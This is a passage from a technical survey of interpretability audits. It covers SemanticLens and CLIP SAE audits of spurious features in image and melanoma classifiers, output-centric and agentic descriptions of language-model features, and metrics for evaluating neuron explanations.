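To test whether the spurious features could change the network's output, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of them with the image generator Stable Diffusion and compared the network's "ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real pictures of oxen. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random ox picture scores higher than a random generated one. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

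For pictures with only one of the three features, the AUC was above 0.98, so each feature alone had little effect. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. The network has 1,000 possible answers, so this is a serious error, and testing one feature at a time would have missed it. The result depends on the image generator leaving oxen out of its pictures of carts.

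A comparison with VGG-16 gives better evidence that the labels were right, because they predicted a difference in behaviour between the two networks. The audit had found components for carts and savannas in both networks, but relevant palm-tree components only in the ResNet. Pictures of a person pulling a cart in a savanna brought the AUC below 0.9 in both. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet was affected much more than VGG-16. But the test did not remove the components, so it doesn't show how much of the effect went through them.

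### Twenty-six more classes

The team repeated the alignment step for 26 other ImageNet classes, using about 15 valid phrases for each. Every class had at least one relevant component that did not match a valid concept. For example, snow was relevant to "shovel", children to "screwdriver", and Black people to "steel drum".

"Not fully aligned" is a strict standard, because a single stray component fails the whole class. A component can also fail because the list of phrases is incomplete or badly worded. The phrases for "shovel" include "dark footstep", and those for "beer glass" include "cold glass touch", which no picture can show. The examples of snow and children are more convincing than the count, because anyone can see that they are not parts of the object. A snow component may still help the network recognise snow shovels, so whether it is acceptable depends on what the classifier is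 for. Unlike the ox audit, this audit did not test the network on pictures showing only the suspicious features.

The preprint describes SemanticLens as working without human input, while the project page, Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, describes it as working with "minimal human input". The second description is more accurate because people still decide which concepts are valid and inspect the components that match neither list, although no one has to label thousands of neurons by hand.

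### The melanoma model

Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions, using a public collection of 25,331 close-up pictures. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and change over time. The team turned these criteria into phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and listed known artefacts (rulers, band-aids, hair, ink marks and reddened skin) as spurious. They embedded the examples with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

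The audit found components for several of the medical criteria, but also for the artefacts. Red skin and blue band-aids counted strongly towards "other", and rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. No melanoma picture in the test data had red skin or a band-aid, so if the training data were similar, both would have been easy shortcuts.

The team tried two repairs. First, they pruned the network by deleting the 40 of 512 components in its penultimate layer that had artefact labels. Separately, they removed pictures with artefacts from the training data, added artificial artefacts to random pictures, and retrained the network. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean pictures, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

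The team tested the repairs by adding artefacts to clean pictures. They pasted in rulers and band-aids cut from real pictures, or mixed in 30% of a uniform reddish colour. Pruning barely helped, and the red tint still reduced the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to all three artefacts.

### What the failed pruning implies

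In a VGG network, every path from the input image to the output passes through the layer the team pruned. Any influence an artefact still had after pruning must therefore have passed through the 472 remaining components. The labels may have been right about the 40 pruned components, but those 40 were far from a complete list of the components that artefacts acted through.

Labels based on top examples could easily miss a component that responds moderately to red skin, because its 20 strongest examples, the number used for this model, may show something else. SemanticLens also labels VGG networks less well than ResNets. In a separate test on ImageNet networks, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 pictures for each possible label and measured how strongly the neuron responded. The score runs from 0, if the neuron responded least to the chosen label, to 1, if it responded most. With 1,344 labels,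 SemanticLens averaged 0.39 on VGG-16, compared with 0.49 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.20 for random labels. With a shorter list of objects and their parts, SemanticLens did slightly better than CLIP-Dissect on both VGG-16 and the ResNet. The team suspects that the crops for VGG neurons are less coherent, so a plain average blurs them, and suggests giving more weight to the crops that activate the neuron most.

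The direction of the change is also odd. If red skin counts towards "other", a red tint should make the network answer "other" more often and so raise accuracy on non-melanoma pictures, but that accuracy fell. Perhaps unlabelled components react to red in the opposite way. The tint also covers the lesion, where colour is legitimate evidence, so the test may have measured more than reliance on the background.

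Shah and colleagues chose which components to ablate by measured effect instead of by label, and had more success against their planted blue square. The two studies used different networks and artefacts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest choosing components by measured effect here too, after using the labels to identify the artefact.

Retraining worked without a complete list because it could change every weight. It needed only the name of each artefact and some examples, which the audit supplied. It also had an advantage in this test because the retrained network had already seen artificial artefacts.

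### Auditing CLIP itself

SemanticLens gets its labels from CLIP or a similar model, which may itself have learned spurious correlations. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied the same combination of labels and relevance scores to CLIP. Single neurons in CLIP's vision transformer are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained SAEs on the vector from which CLIP computes an image's final embedding. Each SAE has 30,000 features and keeps only the 64 strongest for each image.

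CLIP's output y is the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding x and a text's embedding t. The study estimates each feature's relevance as activation times gradient. If we leave out a normalisation step inside CLIP, and both t and the feature's direction vⱼ have length 1, the estimate is

relevance of j ≈ (aⱼ / ‖x‖) · (cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x))

The first cosine is the score from the Logit Lens, a common method that compares a feature's direction with the output and ignores the rest of the image. The second part corrects for an effect the Logit Lens cannot show. A feature that points away from the text can lower the similarity by pulling the whole embedding in another direction.

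Suppose t = (1, 0) and a picture has two features, one with direction (1, 0) and activation 3, the other with direction (0, 1) and activation 4. The embedding is (3, 4), its length is 5, and y is 3/5 = 0.6. The Logit Lens assigns 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The relevance of the first is 3/5 · (1 − 0.6 · 0.6) = 0.384, and that of the second is 4/5 · (0 − 0.6 · 0.8) = −0.384. Deleting the first feature lowers y by 0.6, and deleting the second raises it by 0.4, so the relevance estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes.

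The estimate can also fail completely. If the picture has only the first feature, y is 1 and the feature's relevance is 1 − 1 · 1 = 0, although the match depends entirely on it. Making the feature slightly weaker shortens the embedding without changing its direction, so the gradient is zero.

### Deletion and insertion tests

To test the scores, Dreyer and colleagues used 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the text. In the deletion test, they set the ten most relevant features to zero one after another and recorded how far the similarity fell. In the insertion test, they set all features to zero and restored the most relevant ones first. If the ranking is good, the similarity should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second.

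Activation times gradient and integrated gradients did best overall in a comparison that also included the Logit Lens, the Logit Lens multiplied by activation, activation alone, and a random order. Integrated gradients did slightly better when many features were deleted, but required about ten times as much computation. The Logit Lens multiplied by activation was about as good as the gradient methods at deletion but often worse at insertion, where few features are present and the correction matters more.

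Activation alone was a poor guide to how much a feature contributed to the match. In the two largest CLIP models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing or even reduced the match. Melander and colleagues had found much the same in ResNet-50.

The team also ranked features by their average relevance on a set of reference pictures and deleted the same features for every picture in a class. The ranking was much worse when the reference pictures came from random classes, and the plain Logit Lens then did best. A relevance score for a class is therefore only useful if the examiner averages it over pictures of that class. The tests are also easier than they would be for earlier layers, because only a normalisation step and one matrix separate these features from the output.

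### Finding unexpected features

In one of the larger CLIP models, 17,455 SAE features were active on at least 20 pictures. Most had low clarity, but strongly active features tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75. Because activation is a factor in relevance, the features that matter most are often easier to interpret, which helps an examiner. The SAE features received 5,363 different labels, while the directions found by principal component analysis received fewer than 500.

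One of the study's two rules for finding surprises selects features that are relevant, or at least strongly active, but match none of the expected labels. When the labels were the class names of a larger version of ImageNet, the rule selected features for clip art, video game graphics, maps of US states, watermarks and car logos.

The other rule looks for features that matter more than they should. For each class and feature, the program records the relevance on correct pictures and calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then examines pictures of *other* things that CLIP nevertheless matches strongly with the class name, and calculates

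z = (relevance − μ) / σ

A feature with z above 3 is suspicious. In an invented example, if a feature's relevance to "crane" averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a relevance of 0.04 gives z = 4. Unlike the ox audit, this rule doesn't require a list of spurious concepts, but someone still has to look at each suspicious feature and decide what went wrong.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this rule to a fifth of the ImageNet training pictures and found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. Some involved class names with several meanings, like "crane" for the bird and the machine. Others involved compound nouns, like "Egyptian cat", where a picture may match only one of the words. In a third group, CLIP responded to text written in the picture. The rest were spurious correlations.

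They then measured how well CLIP separated the true pictures from the misleading ones, and whether a more descriptive prompt helped. The last column shows the change in AUC when they replaced the short class name with a longer description inside a phrase such as "an image of a".

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 |
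| Compound noun | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.005 |

In about two thirds of the cases, the problem is the text, not a component that should not exist. A feature for construction cranes works correctly when it responds to one, and a user who meant the bird can fix the mistake with a fuller description. Better wording did not fix spurious correlations, which come from what CLIP learned about images.

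The study also compared CLIP with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations but worse on ambiguous words and written text. The choice of test images may have exaggerated both differences. The ambiguous cases came from a search for CLIP's own mistakes. The spurious cases included 50 artefacts that other researchers had found by studying an ImageNet classifier, though it is unclear whether these are among the 57 spurious cases in the table.

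### The red-hue shortcut

The same study also tested a linear melanoma classifier trained on WhyLesionCLIP's image embeddings. Two of the features most relevant to "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds, and accounted on average for 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance. When Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red values in the test images, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other conditions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness therefore pushed the classifier toward "not melanoma". The direction of this change agrees with the relevance scores, unlike in the VGG-16 experiment.

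They did not repair the classifier by deleting the two features. Instead, they used one of them to choose non-melanoma pictures with a lot of red and others with little. Subtracting the average embedding of the second group from that of the first gave a direction u for redness. During training, they then shifted each embedding at random along this direction:

x′ = x + α(p − 0.5)u

The number p is random between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the shifts and was 0.5 in the main experiment. The shifts made redness vary independently of the diagnosis, so it was a less useful clue. After this training, extra red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. Larger values of α reduced this drop further.

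This repair depends less on a complete explanation than pruning does. If the SAE spreads redness over twenty features, pruning two of them leaves the rest, but the average difference between red and less red pictures can include all twenty. The repair also takes little compute, because only the linear classifier needs retraining. However, the direction may also contain other properties that happen to go with red skin in these pictures.

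After the repair, the feature used to find the direction counted slightly towards melanoma. The team considers this valid if the red is in the lesion itself. The feature's activation doesn't show whether it is, because the SAE represents the whole image without recording where the red is.

### Later work

*From What to How* extends SemanticLens, but it comes from the same institute and has most of the same authors, so it is not an independent replication. The team has published its code for both studies, so other groups can rerun the audits with their own lists of concepts.

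*X-SYS* (2026), a design for interactive explanation systems, includes a direct continuation of SemanticLens. One view maps a layer's components, with similar ones close together, and lets an examiner search them with text. The other shows which components contributed to a single prediction and lets the examiner suppress or amplify them. This makes it practical to check a component's label against its effect before relying on the label, which might have exposed the problem with the 40 pruned components sooner.

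*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies units smaller than a neuron by dividing each neuron's contribution according to the attention head it passes through. The resulting neuron-head pairs often have a narrower meaning than the neuron, such as clothing with butterflies on it instead of butterflies in general, so an examiner could remove one use of a neuron and keep the others. The paper also found that it takes fewer pairs than whole neurons to account for most of the output.

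*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels directions in the weights of CLIP's attention heads without running the model on a dataset. In one head of a large CLIP model, the leading directions all concern locations. A language model then identifies directions that look spurious for a task so that the examiner can suppress them. Because the labels do not depend on example pictures, this approach could reveal a component that no picture in the probing dataset activates. SemanticLens would have no meaningful examples for such a component.

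## Joining the levels in language models

In an image classifier, a component's effect on the output can be described by naming a few classes. A language model outputs text, and the words a component promotes can differ in theme from the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. An examiner who saw only the activating sentences or only the steered text would call it a business feature or a war feature, respectively. Together, the two observations suggest that it promotes "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

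### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

Vocabulary projection finds a feature's promoted words from the weights. It treats the feature's output direction v as if it were the whole running list of numbers at the end of the model, and converts it into logits:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step, and W is the matrix that converts the running list into a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the running list has two entries and W has the rows (3, 1) for "war", (1, 2) for "trade" and (−2, 1) for "peace". Leaving out the normalisation, a feature with v = (1, 0.5) gives "war" a score of 3.5, "trade" 2 and "peace" −1.5. The method takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and prompts a language model, GPT-4o mini, to describe the theme.

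This is the Logit Lens applied to text, and it leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. The other method, token change, includes their effect. It runs the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each and records the logits. It then fixes the feature at a high activation, runs the excerpts again, and averages the change in each token's logit over all positions. GPT-4o mini describes the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most. Token change intervenes on the model, but most random excerpts would not activate the feature on their own. For the business feature, it would mostly measure the effect of forcing the feature on in text such as a recipe or code.

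Both methods require far less computation than collecting activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every MLP feature in Gemma-2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with activating examples from a fairly small sample of text, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with vocabulary projection and 9.9 × 10¹³ with token change. However, both methods describe a feature through tokens, and a feature that tracks position in a text may have no tokens that express it.

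There are two ways to add the input side. The raw combination gives the activating examples and the token lists to GPT-4o mini, which writes one description from all of them. The concatenated combination joins the descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from each source separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model summarise the separate descriptions, but the summaries did worse.

Two kinds of evidence can cover the same level. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a similar combination as a baseline, with 20 activating examples and a vocabulary projection for each neuron. But this baseline projects the neuron's incoming weights, so both sources describe what activates the neuron.

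### A test for each end

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions separately for inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.

This test is lenient because it compares a description only against unrelated sentences. Its difficulty also depends on the type of component. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a meaningless description should pass about half the time. An SAE feature can stay at zero on all ten sentences, and then the description fails. The input scores of neurons and SAE features are therefore not comparable.

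In the steering test, the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature fixed at four strengths, which gives 12 texts. A program produces two more sets of 12 by steering two random features, and a language model has to pick the set that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The program sets the strengths so that each feature changes the model's next-token predictions by about the same amount. When the researchers steered harder, the text became incoherent. For example, a feature for buying things made the model keep repeating "purchase".

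They tested 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the steering test. "Residual" features come from SAEs trained on the running list, and "MLP" features come from SAEs trained on the MLP blocks.

| Description based on | Gemma, residual | Gemma, MLP | Llama, residual | Llama Instruct, neurons |
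|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, concatenated | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

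Among the single methods, activating examples always did best on the input test. The output methods usually did best on the steering test, though less consistently than the paper's summary implies. For Llama's residual features, activating examples matched token change on that test and beat vocabulary projection by more than seven points.

The Gemma results give the strongest support for combining the levels, because the raw combination beat each method used alone on both tests. In the other results, no combination of all three methods was clearly best on both. The raw version tends to do better on inputs and the concatenated version on steering, which the researchers think may come from the format of the descriptions. Descriptions of MLP features and neurons did poorly on the steering test. With activating examples alone, the score for Gemma's MLP features was barely distinguishable from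 guessing.

Combinations generally did better, but one input method was an exception. For the Llama Instruct neurons, the researchers also had descriptions from an existing pipeline that writes several candidates from activating examples and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activation. These scored 89.8% on the input test, more than any combination, but only 39.0% on the steering test. The extra work improved the input description a little but left most of the neuron's effect undescribed.

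### Features that looked dead

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a component when no text in the probing dataset does. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of features were dead in this sense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features and created about 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Some prompts were sentences that a language model wrote from the descriptions, and others were random combinations of the tokens.

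Of the features, 576 activated on at least one prompt, 491 of them residual and 85 from MLP blocks. One feature's projected tokens were about games and players. It activated on a line about "player agency" and branching narratives, and steering it made the model write about games. Without the output explanation, an examiner would have had no label for the feature and no idea which prompts to try.

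These features resemble h4 in the toy ox network, but the method would be less likely to find h4. It assumes that the words a feature promotes or suppresses are related to the words that activate it, but h4 suppresses "ox" and responds to a wheel with a tag. In 423 of the successful cases, a single token at the start of a text was enough, and the experiment did not test randomly chosen tokens for comparison. Almost any thorough search of the vocabulary might have found tokens that activate some of these features.

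### An agent that revises three hypotheses

The raw and concatenated descriptions put both ends side by side, but nobody checks how they relate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, make this relation a separate claim. Their program, Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI), appeared in September 2026. It is an agent built on a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it writes three hypotheses for each SAE feature. In the paper's example:

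- The input hypothesis is that the feature activates on words about cats, such as "kitten".
- The output hypothesis is that amplifying it promotes affectionate words, such as "cute" and "lovely".
- The functional hypothesis is that references to cats make the model more likely to use affectionate language.

Each hypothesis gets its own score. For the input, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and prompts on neighbouring subjects that should not. A is the share of the first group that activates the feature above a threshold, and B is the share of the second group that does not. The score is

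input score = 2AB / (A + B)

If every cat prompt activates the feature but half the dog prompts do too, then A = 1, B = 0.5 and the score is 0.67. Passing requires both A and B to reach 0.8. Near misses such as the dog prompts make this a harder test than the unrelated sentences Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. The near misses follow *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, which introduced a way to choose negative sentences close enough to an explanation to expose its errors.

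For the output, the program steers the feature on prompts that already activate it, normally at the token where it is most active. It lists the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A language model marks the tokens that fit the output hypothesis, and the program calculates

output score = (rise in matching promoted tokens − fall in matching suppressed tokens) / total rise in promoted tokens

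Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 3. The pass mark is 0.5. The hypothesis "affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6 = 0.83 and passes. The broader hypothesis "words for an animal's character" also matches "fierce", which the feature suppresses, so it scores (5 − 3)/6 = 0.33 and fails. An earlier version of the score had no penalty for matching suppressed words, and vague descriptions that covered nearly every token did well.

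For the functional score, a language model rates from 1 to 5 whether the third hypothesis connects the two ends in a way the evidence supports. A 3 means the relation is plausible but weakly grounded. The pass mark is 4, which means the relation is clear and has representative evidence from both ends.

### The repair loop

When a hypothesis fails, the agent makes the smallest change that the evidence supports. If too few prompts activate the feature, it narrows the input hypothesis to the tokens that did activate it. If near misses activate the feature, it adds explicit exclusions and writes harder near misses. If the output score is low, it looks at more tokens, tries other steering prompts or changes the scope of the description. If only the functional score is low, it rewrites that hypothesis or steers at another position or strength to get new evidence. It then reruns only the affected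 steps, for at most ten rounds, and keeps the best complete set of three hypotheses.

The first description of one feature in layer 18 mixed "added" with broader words about supplements, and it failed every test. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed the description to words for adding something, including "append" and "bolt on", and excluded words like "extra". The new description passed all three tests.

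The agent can take activating examples from Neuronpedia or scan the vocabulary itself by running the model on very short prompts, each with a different token. Another feature in layer 18 did not activate on any of 255,994 tokens when each stood alone, so it would have seemed dead from that scan. But when the agent put "Despite" in front of each token and scanned again, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless".

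For a single feature, this search processes 87% fewer input tokens than Neuronpedia's pass through a corpus. For 100 features, it processes 86% more, because one corpus pass covers all the features while each extra scan covers only one. The search is therefore better suited to examining a few suspicious components than to documenting a whole model.

### Comparison with other methods

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with token change, with SAGE, an agent that describes only inputs, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All features came from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Input and output scores are in percent.

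| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3 | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token change | 100 | – | 27.8 | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4 | 66.7 | 4.0 | 758,000 |

The limited version of Claude Code used more tokens than DAFI because it could always finish a round it had started. Without a limit, Claude Code did about as well as DAFI on two of the three scores but used more than 17 times as many tokens.

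The gap between DAFI and token change, 66.7 to 27.8, is hard to interpret. DAFI uses the output score to revise its description, while token change makes a single attempt without using the score. DAFI's published scores also come from its best round. If scores vary between rounds partly by chance, picking the best round raises the average even when the description has not improved. Scoring the final descriptions on fresh prompts would remove this advantage.

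Revision still raised the number of features that passed all three tests from 20 to 200, out of 250. If a pass had required a functional score of 5 instead of 4, only 41 would have passed after revision. The agent also stores repairs that worked and reuses them. After it had worked on 120 features, the share of 50 unseen features that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%.

Liu and colleagues also used the descriptions to predict which features would steer the model well, an outcome that the repair loop does not optimise directly. They took 500 concept-feature pairs from the steering benchmark AxBench and had a language model use DAFI's descriptions and scores to choose promising pairs. The chosen pairs scored 23.2% higher than the unfiltered set, averaged over different numbers of retained pairs.

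They scored 30.5% higher than pairs chosen with a filter from *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025). That paper found that features steer well when their top projected tokens match what the model writes under steering, and relatively badly when those tokens only match what activates the feature. The two percentages imply that the older filter did slightly worse than no filter. The filter's original success was on a larger Gemma model, with a different judge, prompts and steering strengths, so the new result doesn't refute it. But an output score that works on one model may not work on another.

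### Equivalent, shifted and broken meanings

For 215 of the 250 features, the input and output hypotheses both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these features by how the two meanings relate. A language model proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

| Relation | Share | Feature activates on | Feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
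| Shift | 63.7% | "tourism" | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For the masonry feature, one label is enough. An examiner who knows that it responds to building materials can guess what it promotes.

The label "tourism" is accurate but omits the resort names in the feature's output description, which could matter if a travel assistant must not favour particular resorts. A search for components that respond to resort names would miss this feature, since "tourism" sounds harmless, but a search through the output descriptions would find it. The examiner would still have to decide whether naming these places is a fault, because a model that knows about travel needs some way to produce place names.

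A shift between what an SAE feature detects and what it promotes is not surprising, because a language model predicts the next word, and the most useful words to promote after "tourism" are seldom synonyms of it. Several of the paper's other cases fit this explanation. One feature activates on text about eligibility for a programme and promotes "apply" and "file". Another activates on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading".

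The "progress" feature is more puzzling. Both descriptions passed their tests, but nothing in the evidence connects progress with British spelling and vocabulary. "Break" means only that no connection has enough support so far. The feature comes from layer 0, so 25 layers can transform its effect before it reaches the output. British writers may use some forms of "progress" more often, and the model may have learned the association. The feature may also promote the British words through an accidental overlap of directions. The difference matters to an examiner because a learned association should appear in normal use, while an accidental overlap might matter only when somebody steers the feature hard.

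The exact shares depend on how one separates the categories. Two researchers independently labelled 40 features and agreed on the relation in 70% of cases. For example, the paper counts a feature that activates on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" as a shift, but someone else could reasonably call the two descriptions equivalent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, and 41% had similar input and output descriptions. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and 13% had no clear relation. The categories don't match Liu and colleagues' exactly, but in both samples a single label would have misdescribed or narrowed the role of many features.

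### The path between the ends

A functional hypothesis such as "tourism brings destinations to mind" describes how two themes relate, though it can sound like an account of how the model works. The judge receives the activating texts, the changes in the output and the three hypotheses, but nothing about the layers between. Liu and colleagues instruct the program not to invent an intermediate mechanism that it has not observed. As a result, two models with different mechanisms can get the same three hypotheses and the same scores.

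Suppose s is the activation of a tourism feature, and x is 1 if the prompt asks about Asia and 0 otherwise. In model P, the feature raises the logit of "Malibu" directly by 2s. In model Q, the feature acts through a later component, m = ReLU(s − 2x), which raises the logit by 2m.

| Prompt | s | Rise in "Malibu", model P | Rise in "Malibu", model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism in general | 1 | 2 | 2 |
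| Tourism in Asia | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If no test prompt mentions Asia, the two models look the same. In both, the feature responds to tourism, steering it from 0 to 1 promotes "Malibu" by 2, and a judge would find the connection equally convincing. But the description is wrong for model Q on prompts about Thailand. Deleting m would also remove the effect in Q, while P has no such component to delete.

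More prompts could expose the difference, but only if the examiner thinks to include one about Asia. DAFI uses at most five steering prompts for each feature, and earlier studies that Hoang and colleagues cite found that the effects of steering can vary between prompts and sometimes go against the intended direction. Intervening on the path can distinguish P from Q without a prompt about Asia. The examiner raises s from 0 to 1 on an ordinary tourism prompt while holding m at zero. "Malibu" still rises by 2 if the effect is direct, but doesn't rise if the effect goes through m. In a real model, an attribution graph could suggest which later components to hold fixed, although other components can compensate and make the result less clear.

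The functional score is also weakened by language models' skill at finding connections. A judge could link tourism to "mortar" through hotel construction, or "progress" to "whilst" through Victorian industry. An easy control would be to shuffle the output descriptions among features, have the agent write new functional hypotheses for the mismatched pairs, and count how many score 4 or more. If many did, a high score would be weak evidence about the feature. A low count would suggest that the judge can at least tell real pairs from random ones, though it would still give models P and Q the same mark.

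## How the explanations themselves are tested

Shuffling the descriptions among the features would test whether the judge gives low scores to descriptions that don't match. Every method of scoring explanations needs a check like this, because a lenient method accepts wrong descriptions, and any audit that uses them then relies on those errors.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared how 19 studies scored input-level descriptions and found that all the methods fit one form, which they call NeuronEval. The examiner makes two lists over the same inputs. List a holds the component's activation on each input, and list c records whether each input fits the description, with a yes or no or with a probability. The score is a function of the two lists, s(a, c).

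Methods differ in the function, the probing dataset, and whether an entry stands for a whole input or for one pixel or token. They also differ in the source of c, which may be dataset labels, human raters, a language model, or the prompt that generated the input. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a description should be scored on different inputs from those used to write it.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

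Two simple functions are recall, the share of activating inputs that match the description, and precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the component. Suppose a neuron activates on pets, and the probing dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Pictures that fit | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | IoU |
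|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| "Cat" | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Pet" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall because recall doesn't count the pictures on which the neuron is inactive. Precision has the opposite flaw, so "dog" and "cat" both score perfectly even though each is too narrow. Researchers often test a label by showing raters the pictures that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits, which measures only recall. Bau and colleagues' raters checked the labels for AlexNet this way, so they may have accepted some that were too broad.

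To find out which metrics have these faults, Oikarinen and colleagues add errors to a correct list c. The missing-labels test changes each "yes" to "no" with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random "no" entries to "yes" until the number of "yes" entries has about doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. Both changes should lower the score. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. The team tested the metrics on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real neurons.

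| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
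| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |

These are the only five of the 18 metrics that pass. Most of the others fail because they are unreliable for rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 100,000 texts, and its description fits those 10 and 10 others. The description is wrong for half the texts it fits, and its IoU is 1/2. But its accuracy, the share of texts on which the description and the feature agree, is 99.99%. This problem especially affects SAE features because training makes them activate rarely.

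Even a good metric can give misleading scores if the sample is poorly chosen. In the last row of the table, half the sample comes from the highest activations and half is random. The 10 texts that the description wrongly covers would almost never appear among 25 random ones, so the correlation is close to recall. The team that described GPT-2 XL's neurons with GPT-4 used this kind of sample. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found fairly low F1 scores for descriptions that had previously scored very well.

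Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The team also used neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, to check whether each metric scored right labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 both 0.81. Precision scored almost as high, at 0.80, perhaps because a list of class names contains few narrower versions of the right answer. Recall scored 0.67. Correlation is a safer choice than cosine similarity, which depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

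### The four scores of FADE

NeuronEval covers only what activates a component. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also tests the component's effect on the output and gives each description four scores.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and a program compares the activations on them with those on random texts from a dataset:

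clarity = |2 · P(a fitting text has the higher activation) − 1|

The clarity score is 0 if the two groups overlap completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Its clarity was low because texts about belts did not reliably activate the feature.

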